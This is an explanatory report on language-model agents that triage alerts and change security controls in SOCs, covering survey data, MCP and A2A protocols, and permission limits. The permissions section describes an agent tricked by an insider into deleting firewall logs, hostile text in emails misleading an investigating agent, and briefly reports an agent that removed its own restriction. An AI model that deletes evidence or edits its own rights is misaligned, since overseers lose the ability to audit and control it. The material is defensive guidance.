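# Language-model agents that operate and adjust cybersecurity controls: how they are built, how they fail and what oversight they need

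## Security controls, security operations and what agents add

A security control is a technical measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack on an organisation's computers. Examples include firewall rules and policies that require employees to enter a code from their phones when they sign in. Until recently, people made almost every decision about these controls, and scripts carried out the routine ones. Since 2023, researchers and software companies have been building language-model agents to do the same work. In an agent, a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads security data, looks up more, and then recommends or takes an action. With the right permissions, an agent can cut a laptop off from the network, lock an employee out of an account or rewrite a firewall rule.

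### Controls and the teams that run them

Network controls decide which traffic may pass. A firewall rule might let anyone on the internet reach a company's public website but block access to its payroll database from outside the office. Endpoint controls run on individual computers. The usual one is endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches the programs on a computer and can stop one that starts encrypting every file it finds. Extended detection and response (XDR) does similar work across several kinds of system, such as email and cloud accounts. Identity controls govern who may sign in, for example by requiring a code from the user's phone, and what they can reach afterwards. Detection rules search records for suspicious patterns, such as one account signing in from Leeds and Singapore within an hour, and raise an alert without blocking anything. Patching fixes weaknesses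 in software, as when an IT team installs a browser update that closes a hole attackers have begun to use.

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors these controls, together with the systems it uses. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides a SOC's work into detection, analysis and response. The team relies on telemetry, which is the logs, alerts and event records that security systems collect. A security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers telemetry from firewalls, computers and applications, puts it into a common format and applies rules and thresholds to produce a ranked list of alerts. Junior analysts triage the list by judging whether each alert is genuine and how much it matters, and they pass the serious ones to more experienced colleagues. The most senior analysts handle major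 incidents and look for intruders that no alert has caught.

To respond, an analyst can use the EDR console to isolate a computer from the network with a click or two. Many teams also keep playbooks, which are fixed sequences of response steps written in advance, and run them through a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) system. A playbook for a phishing email might delete every copy of the message from the company's mailboxes, block the link inside it and open a ticket.

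SOCs are mostly small. The SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, reported in its annual survey that the most common size was two to ten people and that 79% of SOCs operated around the clock (Crowley, 2025, *SANS SOC Survey 2025*). Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time staff, so even a ten-person team has about two people on duty at a time.

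### Why teams want more automation

Alerts arrive faster than those two people can read them. How much faster is uncertain, because most of the figures come from companies that sell products to fix the problem. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that the research firm ViB ran for Prophet Security, a vendor of AI for SOCs. The median organisation received roughly 100 alerts a day, though a few very large ones pulled the mean close to 1,000. A thorough investigation took about 45 minutes at the median and 75 minutes on average. Taken at face value, the medians imply 75 hours of analyst time a day, more than nine full shifts. Respondents left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter. Arguably more worrying, 40% had switched off a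 detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the people to follow up its alerts.

A second vendor, Crogl, sponsored a study with much larger numbers. According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), the average organisation generated 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them and investigated 37%. That is nearly 230 investigations per person per day, or about one every two minutes. Prophet's respondents take 45 minutes per investigation, so the two surveys are almost certainly counting different things, perhaps raw alerts in one and grouped cases in the other. Both suggest that a large share of alerts goes unexamined, but the exact share is uncertain.

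Many of those alerts are false alarms. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe an "overwhelming number of false positives" and the resulting alert fatigue, in which analysts struggle to tell real threats from noise, but they give no rate. The problem is hard to fix because innocent events far outnumber malicious ones, so even an accurate detection rule can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company logs a million events a day, ten of them from an attacker, and a rule catches all ten while wrongly flagging one innocent event in a thousand. The analysts receive about 1,010 alerts, with roughly a hundred false alarms for each real one.

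Hiring has not closed the gap. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), based on a survey of 444 practitioners, found that lack of skilled staff was the top operational challenge, though only 14% named it. Habibzadeh and colleagues cite industry estimates of between 1.8 and 4 million unfilled security jobs worldwide, a range wide enough to suggest that the estimates are rough.

Speed also matters. Security companies measure "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first foothold and the move to a second machine. Kohgadai cites an average of 29 minutes from the security company CrowdStrike, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, also a vendor's page, cites a rival company's figure of 34 minutes. Both companies' figures rest on customer data that outsiders cannot check. Prophet's respondents reported that an alert waits an average of 55 minutes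 before an analyst opens it (the median is 23). If these averages are roughly right, many intruders reach a second machine before an analyst opens the alert.

Attackers now use AI agents too, according to official reports from late 2026. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers had paired software built for authorised security testing with cheap AI models, which made their searches faster, more exhaustive and less expensive. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) said such campaigns had been under way since at least October and listed government and law enforcement among the targets. Earlier that week the American civilian cyber agency, CISA,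 had said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

None of the three agencies quantified the rise. The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, that their tools were noisy and so easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This supports investing in patching and tidy access rules at least as much as in AI defenders. But the time allowed for patching is shrinking. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised IT teams on 1 December to patch within hours, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built.

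### Agents, playbooks and chat assistants

A language model on its own takes a prompt and returns an answer. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers, defines an agent by the loop around the model. The agent observes the current state, selects an action such as a database query, executes it, reasons over the result and repeats these steps until it reaches a conclusion.

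For the alert about Leeds and Singapore, a playbook might check whether Singapore is on a list of approved countries, find that it isn't, force a password reset and stop. A chat assistant does nothing until an analyst asks it a question. It can then explain what the alert means and suggest where to look, but the analyst has to investigate. An agent chooses each step based on what it has found so far, without a sequence written beforehand. It might start by checking which device made the Singapore sign-in. If the device is new, the agent can search for what the account did next, find that someone set up a rule forwarding all mail to an outside address, and conclude that an intruder controls the account. If the device is the company's own VPN server (a relay for remote staff that can make them appear to be abroad), the agent would run a different query next.

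Agents add this flexibility, but they are less predictable than playbooks. A playbook fails, often silently, when a case falls outside the conditions its author imagined, but a team can test every branch in advance. Vectra AI's comparison gives the corresponding weakness of agents as wrong or unrepeatable verdicts, so the same alert may lead to a different answer tomorrow. In practice, the two designs are combined. An agent can investigate freely and then trigger a playbook to carry out the response, so that the unpredictable component doesn't change the controls directly.

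The word "agent" is also used loosely. Nie and colleagues found researchers applying it to systems ranging from a single model with one tool to a team of models with planners and critics. Vectra AI reports that the analyst firm Gartner has warned buyers about "agent washing", the practice of selling assistants as agents.

Automated defence predates language-model agents. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, a contest run by the American military research agency DARPA in which programs found and exploited software flaws without human help. Other research used reinforcement learning, in which a program defended a simulated network many times and learned to favour the moves that scored well. The program could choose only from a short fixed list of moves, such as isolating or restoring a machine, and, unlike a language model,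 it could not read a written alert or a company's policies.

### Reading, responding and changing policy

The damage an agent can do depends on its job. Nie and colleagues observe that an agent that summarises alerts poses different safety risks from one that changes access-control policies. The work can usefully be divided into three kinds, in rising order of risk.

Reading and judging covers triage, investigation and written summaries. The agent queries systems and gives an opinion but doesn't change any controls. If it dismisses an attack as harmless, the attack may continue unnoticed, but the evidence remains in place and a person can review it again.

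A response action is a single act against a suspected attack, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account. If an agent wrongly isolates a salesperson's laptop, one employee loses an afternoon of work, but wrongly isolating the server that handles everyone's sign-ins can stop work across the company. People usually notice the mistake quickly and can undo it.

A policy change is an edit to a rule, policy or configuration that stays in force after the incident. An agent might loosen a sign-in policy, or tell the EDR software to ignore a folder that keeps triggering false alarms. Such an edit can apply to every user at once, and a bad one may leave a security gap without disrupting anything. The boundary with response actions is not sharp either, because a firewall block that an agent adds during an emergency becomes policy if nobody later removes it.

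Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has explained why acting is much harder to automate than reading. An attacker's program gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or doesn't. Defensive work often has no such signal, and it happens on the live systems it is meant to protect. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) relays Chismon's examples of a patch that takes down the VPN and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. Chismon concluded that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it, and advised organisations to start with low-risk uses such as summarising threat intelligence. The NCSC suggests judging any proposed automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Policy changes tend to do badly on reach, and also on reversibility when nobody notices the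 mistake.

The FBI's December announcement, by contrast, urges organisations to automate core containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, and have staff review the actions afterwards. It does not call for a language model to make these decisions, and a playbook could do so instead. The same document says that any internal system that reads untrusted outside information must be unable to change system settings without human validation. On a plain reading, that includes a SOC agent that reads incoming email. The two agencies therefore disagree about whether a person must approve every containment step in advance, but much less about lasting changes.

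### How widely SOCs use agents in late 2026

The most quoted adoption figure, that 79% of SOCs use AI, comes from Crowley's 2026 survey for SANS. The survey had commercial sponsors, including the alerting company Dataminr, which repeats the figure in its *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026). The figure combines the 36% of respondents who had made AI or machine learning a defined part of their operations with the 43% who used it outside any defined workflow. The question covered every kind of AI tool, so a SOC would count if it ran a ten-year-old malware classifier or if an analyst pasted a log into a chatbot. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many SOCs use agents.

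Kohgadai's survey for Prophet Security comes closer. Of its 250 respondents, 40% ran AI in the SOC and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. Those already running it divided as follows:

| What the AI may do | Share of teams running AI |
|---|---|
| Read-only triage | 13% |
| Recommend actions that a human executes | 44% |
| Execute low-risk actions itself | 30% |
| Execute medium-risk actions as well | 13% |

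No respondent gave AI full unsupervised autonomy, and more than half of the teams using AI had a person review every verdict. The other 43% let AI execute something by itself, which is about 17% of everyone surveyed. The true share may be lower, because the survey's sponsor sells the product.

Gartner's estimate is far lower. Vectra AI reports that in June 2026 Gartner put the market penetration of "AI SOC agents" at between 1% and 5%, counting only products that act autonomously. The share of SOCs with an agent in the strict sense probably lies between Gartner's figure and Prophet's 40%, and most of those agents read and assess security data. According to Vectra AI, only triage and investigation are widely available today.

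Doubt about whether AI can do more does not seem to be the main thing limiting its use, at least among managers. Torq, an automation vendor, and Sapio Research surveyed more than 450 security leaders (Torq, *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report*, 2026). Over 90% express confidence in AI for remediation, the repair work after an attack, but fewer than 40% use it for that (Torq, *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights*, 2026).

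Neither Kohgadai nor Crowley gives a separate figure for policy changes. Prophet's survey sorted actions by risk, not type, so a "medium-risk" action could be disabling an account or editing a firewall rule. The British government does intend to let agents make policy changes. Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC plans national defences in which AI agents would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention. The project, Cyber Shield, is meant to fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, and many of these fixes would be lasting changes to live systems. Chismon acknowledged in September, while the NCSC was building Cyber Shield, that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy remained an unsolved problem.

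## The steps from an alert to a changed control

An agent changes a control through a loop of seven steps. Security systems collect telemetry, and correlation software groups related alerts into an incident. Selected evidence then enters the model's context, which is the text the model can process at one time. The model queries tools and revises its analysis until it can propose an action. Other software turns the proposal into a command, and a final check establishes whether the command worked. Information can be lost at every step, including those that involve no AI.

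Suppose an attacker has stolen an accountant's password. At 02:10 the attacker signs in to the accountant's cloud account from an unfamiliar computer. The company doesn't require a phone code for this account, so the password is enough. Over the next twenty minutes the attacker downloads 1,400 files from the company's file store. An agent could respond by ending the session, disabling the account or isolating the accountant's laptop. Afterwards it could propose a stricter sign-in rule.

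### Collecting and grouping the evidence

Collection turns activity into searchable records. In the example, the identity system logs the sign-in and the file store logs each download. EDR software on the accountant's laptop logs neither, because the attacker is using a different computer. If the company never switched on logging for the file store, the agent will find the strange sign-in but no evidence of the theft. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, a reference design from November 2026, treats this kind of coverage as more important than a sophisticated model. It warns that missing identity logs or outdated records of who owns which machine can lead an agent to "a precise answer to the wrong question".

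Correlation software groups related alerts into incidents. Microsoft's Defender portal adds an alert to an existing incident if the alert is closely enough related to those already there. Defender also merges incidents that share users, devices, files or timing, or that fit a known sequence such as a phishing email followed by a click. The accountant appears in both the sign-in alert and the download alert, so Defender would probably put the two alerts in one incident. The exact matching rules are proprietary, so customers can't fully predict which alerts Defender will group.

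Related alerts can still end up in separate incidents. Defender doesn't merge two incidents if one is closed, if they are assigned to different analysts, or if analysts have classified them differently. Suppose the night analyst assumes that the accountant is travelling and closes the sign-in incident at 02:15. The downloads then become a separate incident, and an agent that starts from it sees an employee copying a lot of files, which is odd but not obviously an attack. Alerts can also stay separate when a company splits its logs between several workspaces in Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, because Defender correlates alerts from its other products with those from the primary workspace but not the secondary ones.

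### Investigating the incident

An incident can refer to thousands of records, and the model receives only a selection of them. The agent's software might reduce the 1,400 downloads to a total and five sample file names. If the payroll file isn't among the five, the model has less evidence that the theft is urgent.

The model can make up for a poor selection by requesting more information. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for requests from AI applications to outside tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Lester Thomas, head of new technologies at Vodafone, calls it "almost a de facto standard" in TM Forum's *How telcos are building safe environments for AI agents*.

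An MCP server sits in front of a tool, such as a SIEM, and lists the operations it offers. To find out which device the attacker used, the agent sends the name of the sign-in search, the accountant's username and a time range, and the server returns the matching records. In the version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July, every request carries all the information the server needs to handle it, so the server doesn't have to keep a record of earlier calls. If a later call needs a case number from an earlier one, the model can include it. The tool's name is also in a header, so a company's gateway can allow or refuse the request without reading the rest.

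MCP standardises the format of a request, but the model can still request the wrong data. If two systems record time differently, for example, the model may search the wrong hour and find nothing. It may then treat the empty result as evidence that nothing malicious happened.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested how much a structured investigation improves a model's verdict. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and used two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server. One set covered an attack that included password guessing, and the other covered a quiet period. Ordinary software first produced an overview, with counts of events and the most frequent alert types and network addresses. The workflow then made three kinds of call to the same model, each with its own prompt:

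- The investigator chose up to four prepared queries, could write one more, and had to search the text logs for keywords. Software checked that the queries could only read data and capped each at five rows.
- The summariser condensed the results and estimated how confident it was.
- The judge saw the summary and returned a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. It could also send the case back for one more round.

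For comparison, the judge also received the alert and the overview with no investigation in between. In 400 runs on the attack logs, 100 for each of four models, it never returned a verdict of malicious. It was uncertain in 264 runs and called the attack benign in 136. The full workflow did much better:

| Model | Attack judged malicious | Attack judged benign | Quiet period judged benign | Quiet period left uncertain |
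|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024 version) | 94% | 0% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 85% | 14% |

All the runs used the same two sets of logs, so these percentages measure how consistently each model handled one case and are weak evidence about other attacks. The baseline was also easy to beat, since a judge with only an overview had little evidence. GPT-5-mini scored perfectly on the attack but cleared none of the quiet periods, even though it asked for a second round in 98 of the 100 runs. In a SOC where most alerts are false alarms, a model that behaved this way would leave all of those false alarms for people to settle.

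The judge relies on the summary, so it can't weigh a log line that the summariser leaves out. In the stolen-password case, a summary might mention the unfamiliar computer but omit the downloads, which would make the event look much less serious to the judge.

The workflow only produced recommendations, and no software acted on them. In one run, the judge cited 286 failed sign-ins to a single account and recommended resetting its password and requiring a second proof of identity. Eilertsen and colleagues don't consider the models in their workflow to be full agents.

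### From a proposal to a command

The model uses its findings to write a proposal that names an action, a target and a reason. The proposal can easily leave out any doubt in the findings. If the finding "probably a stolen password" becomes the proposal "disable the account", the person or program that handles the proposal may never see the "probably".

Which action would help depends on how the attacker got the accountant's password. Ending the session forces the attacker to sign in again, which may take only seconds because the stolen password still works. Disabling the account prevents new sign-ins, but the accountant can't work in the morning until someone restores it. Isolating the laptop helps if malicious software on it stole the password. If the accountant typed the password into a fake sign-in page, the laptop may be clean, and isolating it won't affect the attacker. An agent that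 doesn't yet know how the password was stolen has good reason to disable the account first, because this helps in both cases.

Microsoft's version of isolation keeps the computer connected to the Defender service, which continues to monitor it. Defender can also isolate a computer automatically, within seconds and without a language-model agent, when it detects with high confidence that an attacker controls the computer. Microsoft's own figure for the detection threshold is 99% precision, which would mean that about one in every hundred isolations is a mistake. The figure doesn't measure how many compromised computers stay connected.

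Other software translates the model's proposal into a command that the identity system accepts. This software may first compare the proposal with a fixed list of permitted actions, and it needs the access rights to carry the action out. It also has to turn a person's name into an exact account identifier, because if two employees are named Sam Taylor, a mistake could lock out the wrong one.

A single decision may require several commands. Microsoft tells administrators to cut off a user of its identity system, Entra ID, by disabling the account, revoking the user's refresh tokens, which let applications stay signed in without asking for the password again, and disabling the user's devices. If the software translates "lock the attacker out" into only the command to disable the account, it leaves the other two steps undone.

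The July version of MCP also gives tools a way to ask for confirmation before they act. The server replies to the agent's request that it needs more input, such as a yes or no from the user. The agent's software collects the answer and resends the original request with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before its tools run a query that would delete data. A server for an identity system could do the same before disabling an account, though the company using it would still have to make sure a person, not the agent, supplied the answer.

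### Checking whether the command worked

All of these commands can succeed while the attacker keeps downloading. At sign-in, Entra ID also issues an access token, which gives access to a particular application and lasts an hour by default. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) warns that administrators cannot revoke access tokens and must wait for them to expire. At 70 files a minute, an attacker with a full hour left could take another 4,200 files after the company disabled the account.

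The delay varies by application. Microsoft says continuous access evaluation can cancel access in near real time in applications that support it, so CISA's rule has exceptions. Other applications issue their own session tokens when a user signs in. Entra ID can't revoke those tokens directly, so a session may continue until its token expires or the application ends it.

The final check therefore needs fresh telemetry as well as the identity system's reply. A message that the account is disabled confirms only that the command ran. To find out whether the theft has stopped, the agent must query the file store again for new downloads. If it finds any, the loop starts over, perhaps with a command to end the session in the file store itself. Late logs can mislead the agent too, because a ten-minute delay in the file store's records would look like ten minutes without downloads.

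### Changing the rules afterwards

Locking out one attacker does not fix the original weakness, which was that a password alone could open the account. To fix that, the company needs to change its policy. The loop for this is similar, but the main inputs are the company's existing policies and its list of users.

Microsoft sells an agent for this task, the Conditional Access optimization agent. According to Microsoft, it runs every 24 hours and looks for users and applications that the sign-in policies don't cover. When it finds a gap, it can create a new policy that requires a second proof of identity. The new policy starts in report-only mode, in which Entra ID records how the policy would have affected each sign-in but doesn't enforce it. The rollout then proceeds in phases, with a set number of days between them so that administrators can watch for problems. The agent can't change an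 existing policy until an administrator approves the suggestion.

Report-only mode lets administrators do part of the check before a change takes effect. They can see, for example, that a stricter rule would have locked out the warehouse staff, who share a phone. The agent scans for users and applications that are new in the past 24 hours and can review at most 300 users and 150 applications per run. That scan could miss an accountant who joined years ago, although the agent also looks for policies with too many exceptions.

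The company might also want a new detection rule that raises an alert whenever a sign-in from an unfamiliar computer precedes a mass download. *RulePilot* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that turns plain descriptions into such rules for Splunk, a widely used SIEM with its own query language.

RulePilot first breaks the task into parts, such as choosing which logs to search, which records to keep and what to count. It writes each part in a simplified notation with 15 keywords, including FILTER and AGGREGATE, so the model can work out the logic before dealing with Splunk's syntax. It then converts the notation into a rule, checks the syntax and runs the rule on logs in Splunk. If the results don't fit the purpose, it revises the rule and tries again.

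Wang and colleagues tested the rules on nearly 230,000 log records from 61 simulated attack tests on a Windows machine. They compared RulePilot with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used without RulePilot's extra steps. Two of their categories are close to the stolen-password case. For credential theft, RulePilot's rules raised no false alarms but found only 45% of the malicious records, against 26% for GPT-4o alone. For data theft, RulePilot's rules found 50%, against 20% for GPT-4o, and a third of the records they flagged were harmless. The results were weakest for attackers gaining higher privileges, where RulePilot found 21% and GPT-4o found nothing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to descriptions that refer to the telltale behaviour only indirectly.

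RulePilot running on GPT-4o took 78 seconds and cost six cents per rule, while GPT-4o alone took 12 seconds and cost about one cent. The difference is trivial compared with the cost of an analyst's time. But a rule that misses half of the relevant records can give a team false confidence, and Wang and colleagues say a person should validate every rule before deployment.

One of RulePilot's published examples supports that advice. The rule is meant to catch someone who creates a login profile on Amazon's cloud and signs in soon afterwards. Expert reviewers faulted GPT-4o's version for failing to connect the two events properly, while RulePilot's version links them if they occur within five minutes of each other. As printed, however, RulePilot's rule also keeps only records that are both a profile creation and a sign-in. No single record can be both, so the rule would apparently never fire.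 A syntax check would not catch this mistake, and analysts might take the lack of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### One agent or several

A single model can do all the reasoning in the loop. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) describes a network monitor built this way. Separate modules capture traffic, measure performance and look for signs of known attacks. One language model interprets their output and plans a response, and an administrator can accept or override the model's decisions through a dashboard.

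Other designs divide the reasoning among agents. For the stolen password, a coordinator could receive the incident and ask an investigator to examine the sign-in and file records. The coordinator would then pass the findings to an actor, the only agent with permission to disable accounts. The agent that reads data from the attacker's session therefore can't change a control directly. Each agent also has a narrower job. Thomas told TM Forum that Vodafone had found "smaller, tightly scoped agents" more effective, because large ones don't stay on task.

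Dividing the work among several agents can lose information at each handoff. Suppose an accountant working late logs in from a replacement laptop that the IT department issued that afternoon. The investigating agent finds the record of the replacement but reports only "unfamiliar computer". The agent that chooses the response might then disable the accountant's account. A single agent would be more likely to still have the record in its context when it chose an action.

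The case for dividing the work among several agents rests mostly on practitioners' experience. Neither Eilertsen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared their designs with a single agent that had the same tools and data, so their results can't settle the question.

Agents from different suppliers also need a common way to hand over work. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this purpose in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. As the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains, each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and send that agent tasks. In the example, the coordinator would use A2A to give the investigator its assignment, and the investigator would use MCP to search the logs. The stable version added signed cards so that an agent can verify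 another's identity before sending it work, though a signature can't show whether the other agent's conclusions are right.

The telecom operator Orange is using both protocols in a system for its 5G core, the central equipment that manages mobile connections and routes their traffic. Willem Berroubache, a security architect at Orange's research arm, described the system in CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), and InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* gives more detail. A small statistical model first scores the telemetry and passes only unusual samples to the language models. This filter keeps the system fast and affordable, but an attack that resembles normal traffic may never reach an agent.

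For each unusual sample, a triage agent classifies the event and asks a context agent to fetch details of the affected equipment over MCP. If the pattern is new, the triage agent sends out two A2A tasks at once. A detection agent writes a rule that would have caught the pattern earlier, and a response agent proposes a way to contain it. A reviewer agent checks both proposals against safety rules held outside the model, then approves the action, rejects it or passes the case to a human analyst. All messages about a case carry the same tracking number, which Berroubache's team used to reconstruct one automated decision in about fifteen minutes. Berroubache estimates that this would otherwise have taken a day.

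InfoQ reports that the system cut the average times to detect and to respond to incidents by about 40% each. It also generated more than eighty detection rules, and the human time needed for a new rule fell from three hours to about fifteen minutes. These figures come from the operator's internal benchmark against its previous system. InfoQ doesn't give the number of incidents, the language models used or the rate at which the agents made mistakes. The drop in time per rule also covers only the creation of rules. Engineers now maintain the reviewer's policy and audit the agents' work, so the overall saving is probably smaller.

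It is also unclear how much of the system was in regular use. InfoQ calls the design "a current production pattern", while the CNCF article, published in June 2026, describes a platform that was still being developed and rolled out.

The system had a reviewer that judged each action before it happened, but no dedicated agent for the last step of the loop, checking whether the action had the intended effect. The InfoQ article lists this as something its author would now change. In the stolen-password case, a reviewer in a similar system could correctly approve disabling the account, and the attacker could still keep downloading until the access token expired.

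## Tool access, identity and permissions

Least privilege is the principle of giving each user or program only the access its task requires. For example, to lock out an attacker who stole an accountant's password, an agent needs permission to disable accounts, but not to create them, read the company's email or edit the firewall. Least privilege matters more for an agent than for a playbook, because an agent isn't limited to steps written in advance and might use any permission it holds, by mistake or because an attacker has misled it.

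### What access each job needs

Agents that do triage and investigation need only read access. A response agent also needs permission to run a few narrow commands, such as ending a session or isolating a computer. An agent that changes policy needs permission to write settings that stay in force, and the damage it could do depends on which control it changes.

| Control | Read access | Write access | Worst result of a wrong change | How easily undone |
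|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Traffic logs, current rules, a list of which systems must communicate | Add, edit or delete rules | An internal database becomes reachable from the internet, or the company loses its own connection | Quickly, if someone saved the old rules and administrators can still reach the firewall |
| Endpoint (EDR) | Program and file activity on every computer, and who owns each one | Isolate computers, stop programs, tell the software to ignore a folder | Ransomware runs from an ignored folder, or the sign-in server goes offline | Isolation in minutes; encrypted files only from backups |
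| Identity | Sign-in logs, users, groups, administrator roles, sign-in policies | Disable accounts, end sessions, create or edit policies | Everyone is locked out, or an attacker's account no longer needs a second proof of identity | Quickly, if an emergency administrator account still works |
| Detection rule | Telemetry and existing rules | Create, edit or switch off rules | An attack raises no alert | The rule in seconds; missed attacks only by searching old logs, if they still exist |
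| Patching | Installed software, known weaknesses, maintenance times | Install software and restart computers | A faulty update stops every computer at once | Often slowly, because a computer that won't start may need a visit |

Reversing a change to a security control doesn't always repair the harm it caused. An administrator can close a wrongly opened firewall port in seconds, but an attacker may already have copied the database behind it.

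Patching usually needs the broadest access, because the installer must have administrator rights on every computer. A company can avoid giving an agent those rights by letting it decide which patches are most urgent and having ordinary update software install them. This approach is harder to apply to firewalls that offer only one administrator role, because an agent that needs to block one address also gains the power to delete every rule.

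### Why attackers would want the agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand warn in joint guidance that AI agents attract attackers because they gather so much sensitive information in one place, including internal documents and the keys to other systems. A security agent's logs may be even more useful to attackers, since they can show which computers lack patches and which employees sign in with only a password. An agent that looks for gaps in sign-in policies produces, in effect, a list of the accounts that are easiest to break into, so even read-only access needs limits.

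If the agent can also change controls, an attacker who takes it over can switch off the defences. The agencies compare a compromised agent to a malicious insider, who has legitimate access and appears to be working normally. The agent's actions would also look routine in the logs, since the SOC expects it to edit rules and disable accounts. Microsoft similarly advised companies in October to treat AI agents as insiders, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring*.

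### The confused deputy

An attacker can misuse an agent without breaking into it. In the confused deputy problem, someone with few permissions tricks a trusted program into using its greater permissions for them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an organisation that gives an agent broad write access to the file system so that it can install security patches on company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent, in a single message, to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

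The insider probably couldn't have deleted the firewall logs directly, because the operating system would have blocked it. The agent can delete them only because its write access covers far more than the software it updates. When it sends the command, the operating system checks the agent's rights rather than the insider's and allows the deletion. Any surviving record shows the update agent removing files during a patching run, which looks like maintenance. The deleted logs might have shown what the insider had been doing on the network.

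Access rules would protect the logs more dependably than a more careful model. Such a model might refuse the request, but clearing out old logs is ordinary maintenance, so little about the request would look suspicious. The organisation could let the agent write only to the folders where software is installed. Alternatively, the agent could pass on the requester's identity, and the log system could check whether that person may delete logs. Either rule would save the logs even if the model tried to carry out the insider's request.

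The scenario is an illustration, and the agencies don't estimate how often real agents comply with such requests.

Microsoft has described a feature called Dynamic Permissions that would address part of the problem. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) reports that the feature would limit an agent's authority to what its assignment requires and to the time needed to complete it. The agent could never receive authority that its sponsoring employee lacks. If the sponsor were an IT administrator with the right to delete the logs, that rule wouldn't stop the agent from deleting them at the insider's request. Limiting the agent's authority to its assignment might prevent the deletion, as long as the insider's message couldn't add log deletion to the assignment.

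### Six limits on an agent's permissions

The following measures all come from the guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. They operate outside the model, so they can still work when the model is wrong or an attacker has deceived it.

**A separate identity for each agent** makes it possible to trace an action to the agent that took it. If five agents share an account, the log shows that the account deleted a firewall rule but not which agent did it. The SOC also can't shut out one faulty agent without stopping the other four. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and listing it in a register, then refusing access to any agent or key that isn't listed. The register also helps with forgotten agents. Microsoft names agent identities without an owner, along with stale credentials, as a common source of lasting risk. A separate identity doesn't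 limit what an agent can do, though, so the update agent could have deleted the logs even with its own identity.

**Short-lived credentials.** A credential is the key or token that an agent presents to prove its identity. An attacker who copies one that never expires can act as the agent for months. The agencies recommend that credentials expire when the job ends and that agents get access to high-impact actions only when they need it. For example, an agent might get permission to disable accounts during an incident and lose it five minutes later. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends its system for temporary administrator access to AI agents. Short lifetimes offer little protection if the attacker controls the agent, because the agent can request a new credential.

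Some systems check an agent's rights only at start-up. The agencies describe a customer support agent that uses a scheduling tool from another company. An attacker takes over the tool, and the agent continues to rely on its earlier authorisation, which gives the attacker access to sensitive account functions. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. In a SOC, the same flaw could let an agent edit firewall rules three hours after an administrator withdrew that right. Checking rights at every call prevents the agent from relying on outdated authorisation. This adds some delay, but probably very little compared with the time the model takes to choose an action.

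**Separate roles for reading and acting.** If an investigating agent has no write permissions, hostile text in the emails or web requests it reads can't make it change a control directly. Microsoft's Access Review Agent, which helps managers decide whether employees should keep their access, similarly separates recommendations from decisions. Microsoft says the agent saves its recommendations under its own identity, but the final decision is submitted under the reviewer's. The protection is incomplete because hostile text can still lead the investigating agent to pass a false finding to the agent or person who acts.

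**An agent should not be able to edit its own rights.** Otherwise, it could remove any other limit that gets in its way. At least one agent has removed its own restriction with no attacker involved. The rule is harder to apply to security agents than to most others, because their job may be to edit access rules. For example, an agent that manages a company's user groups could add itself to a group with administrator rights, and so gain those rights without changing its own list of permissions. The rule therefore has to cover any group or policy that can affect the agent's rights.

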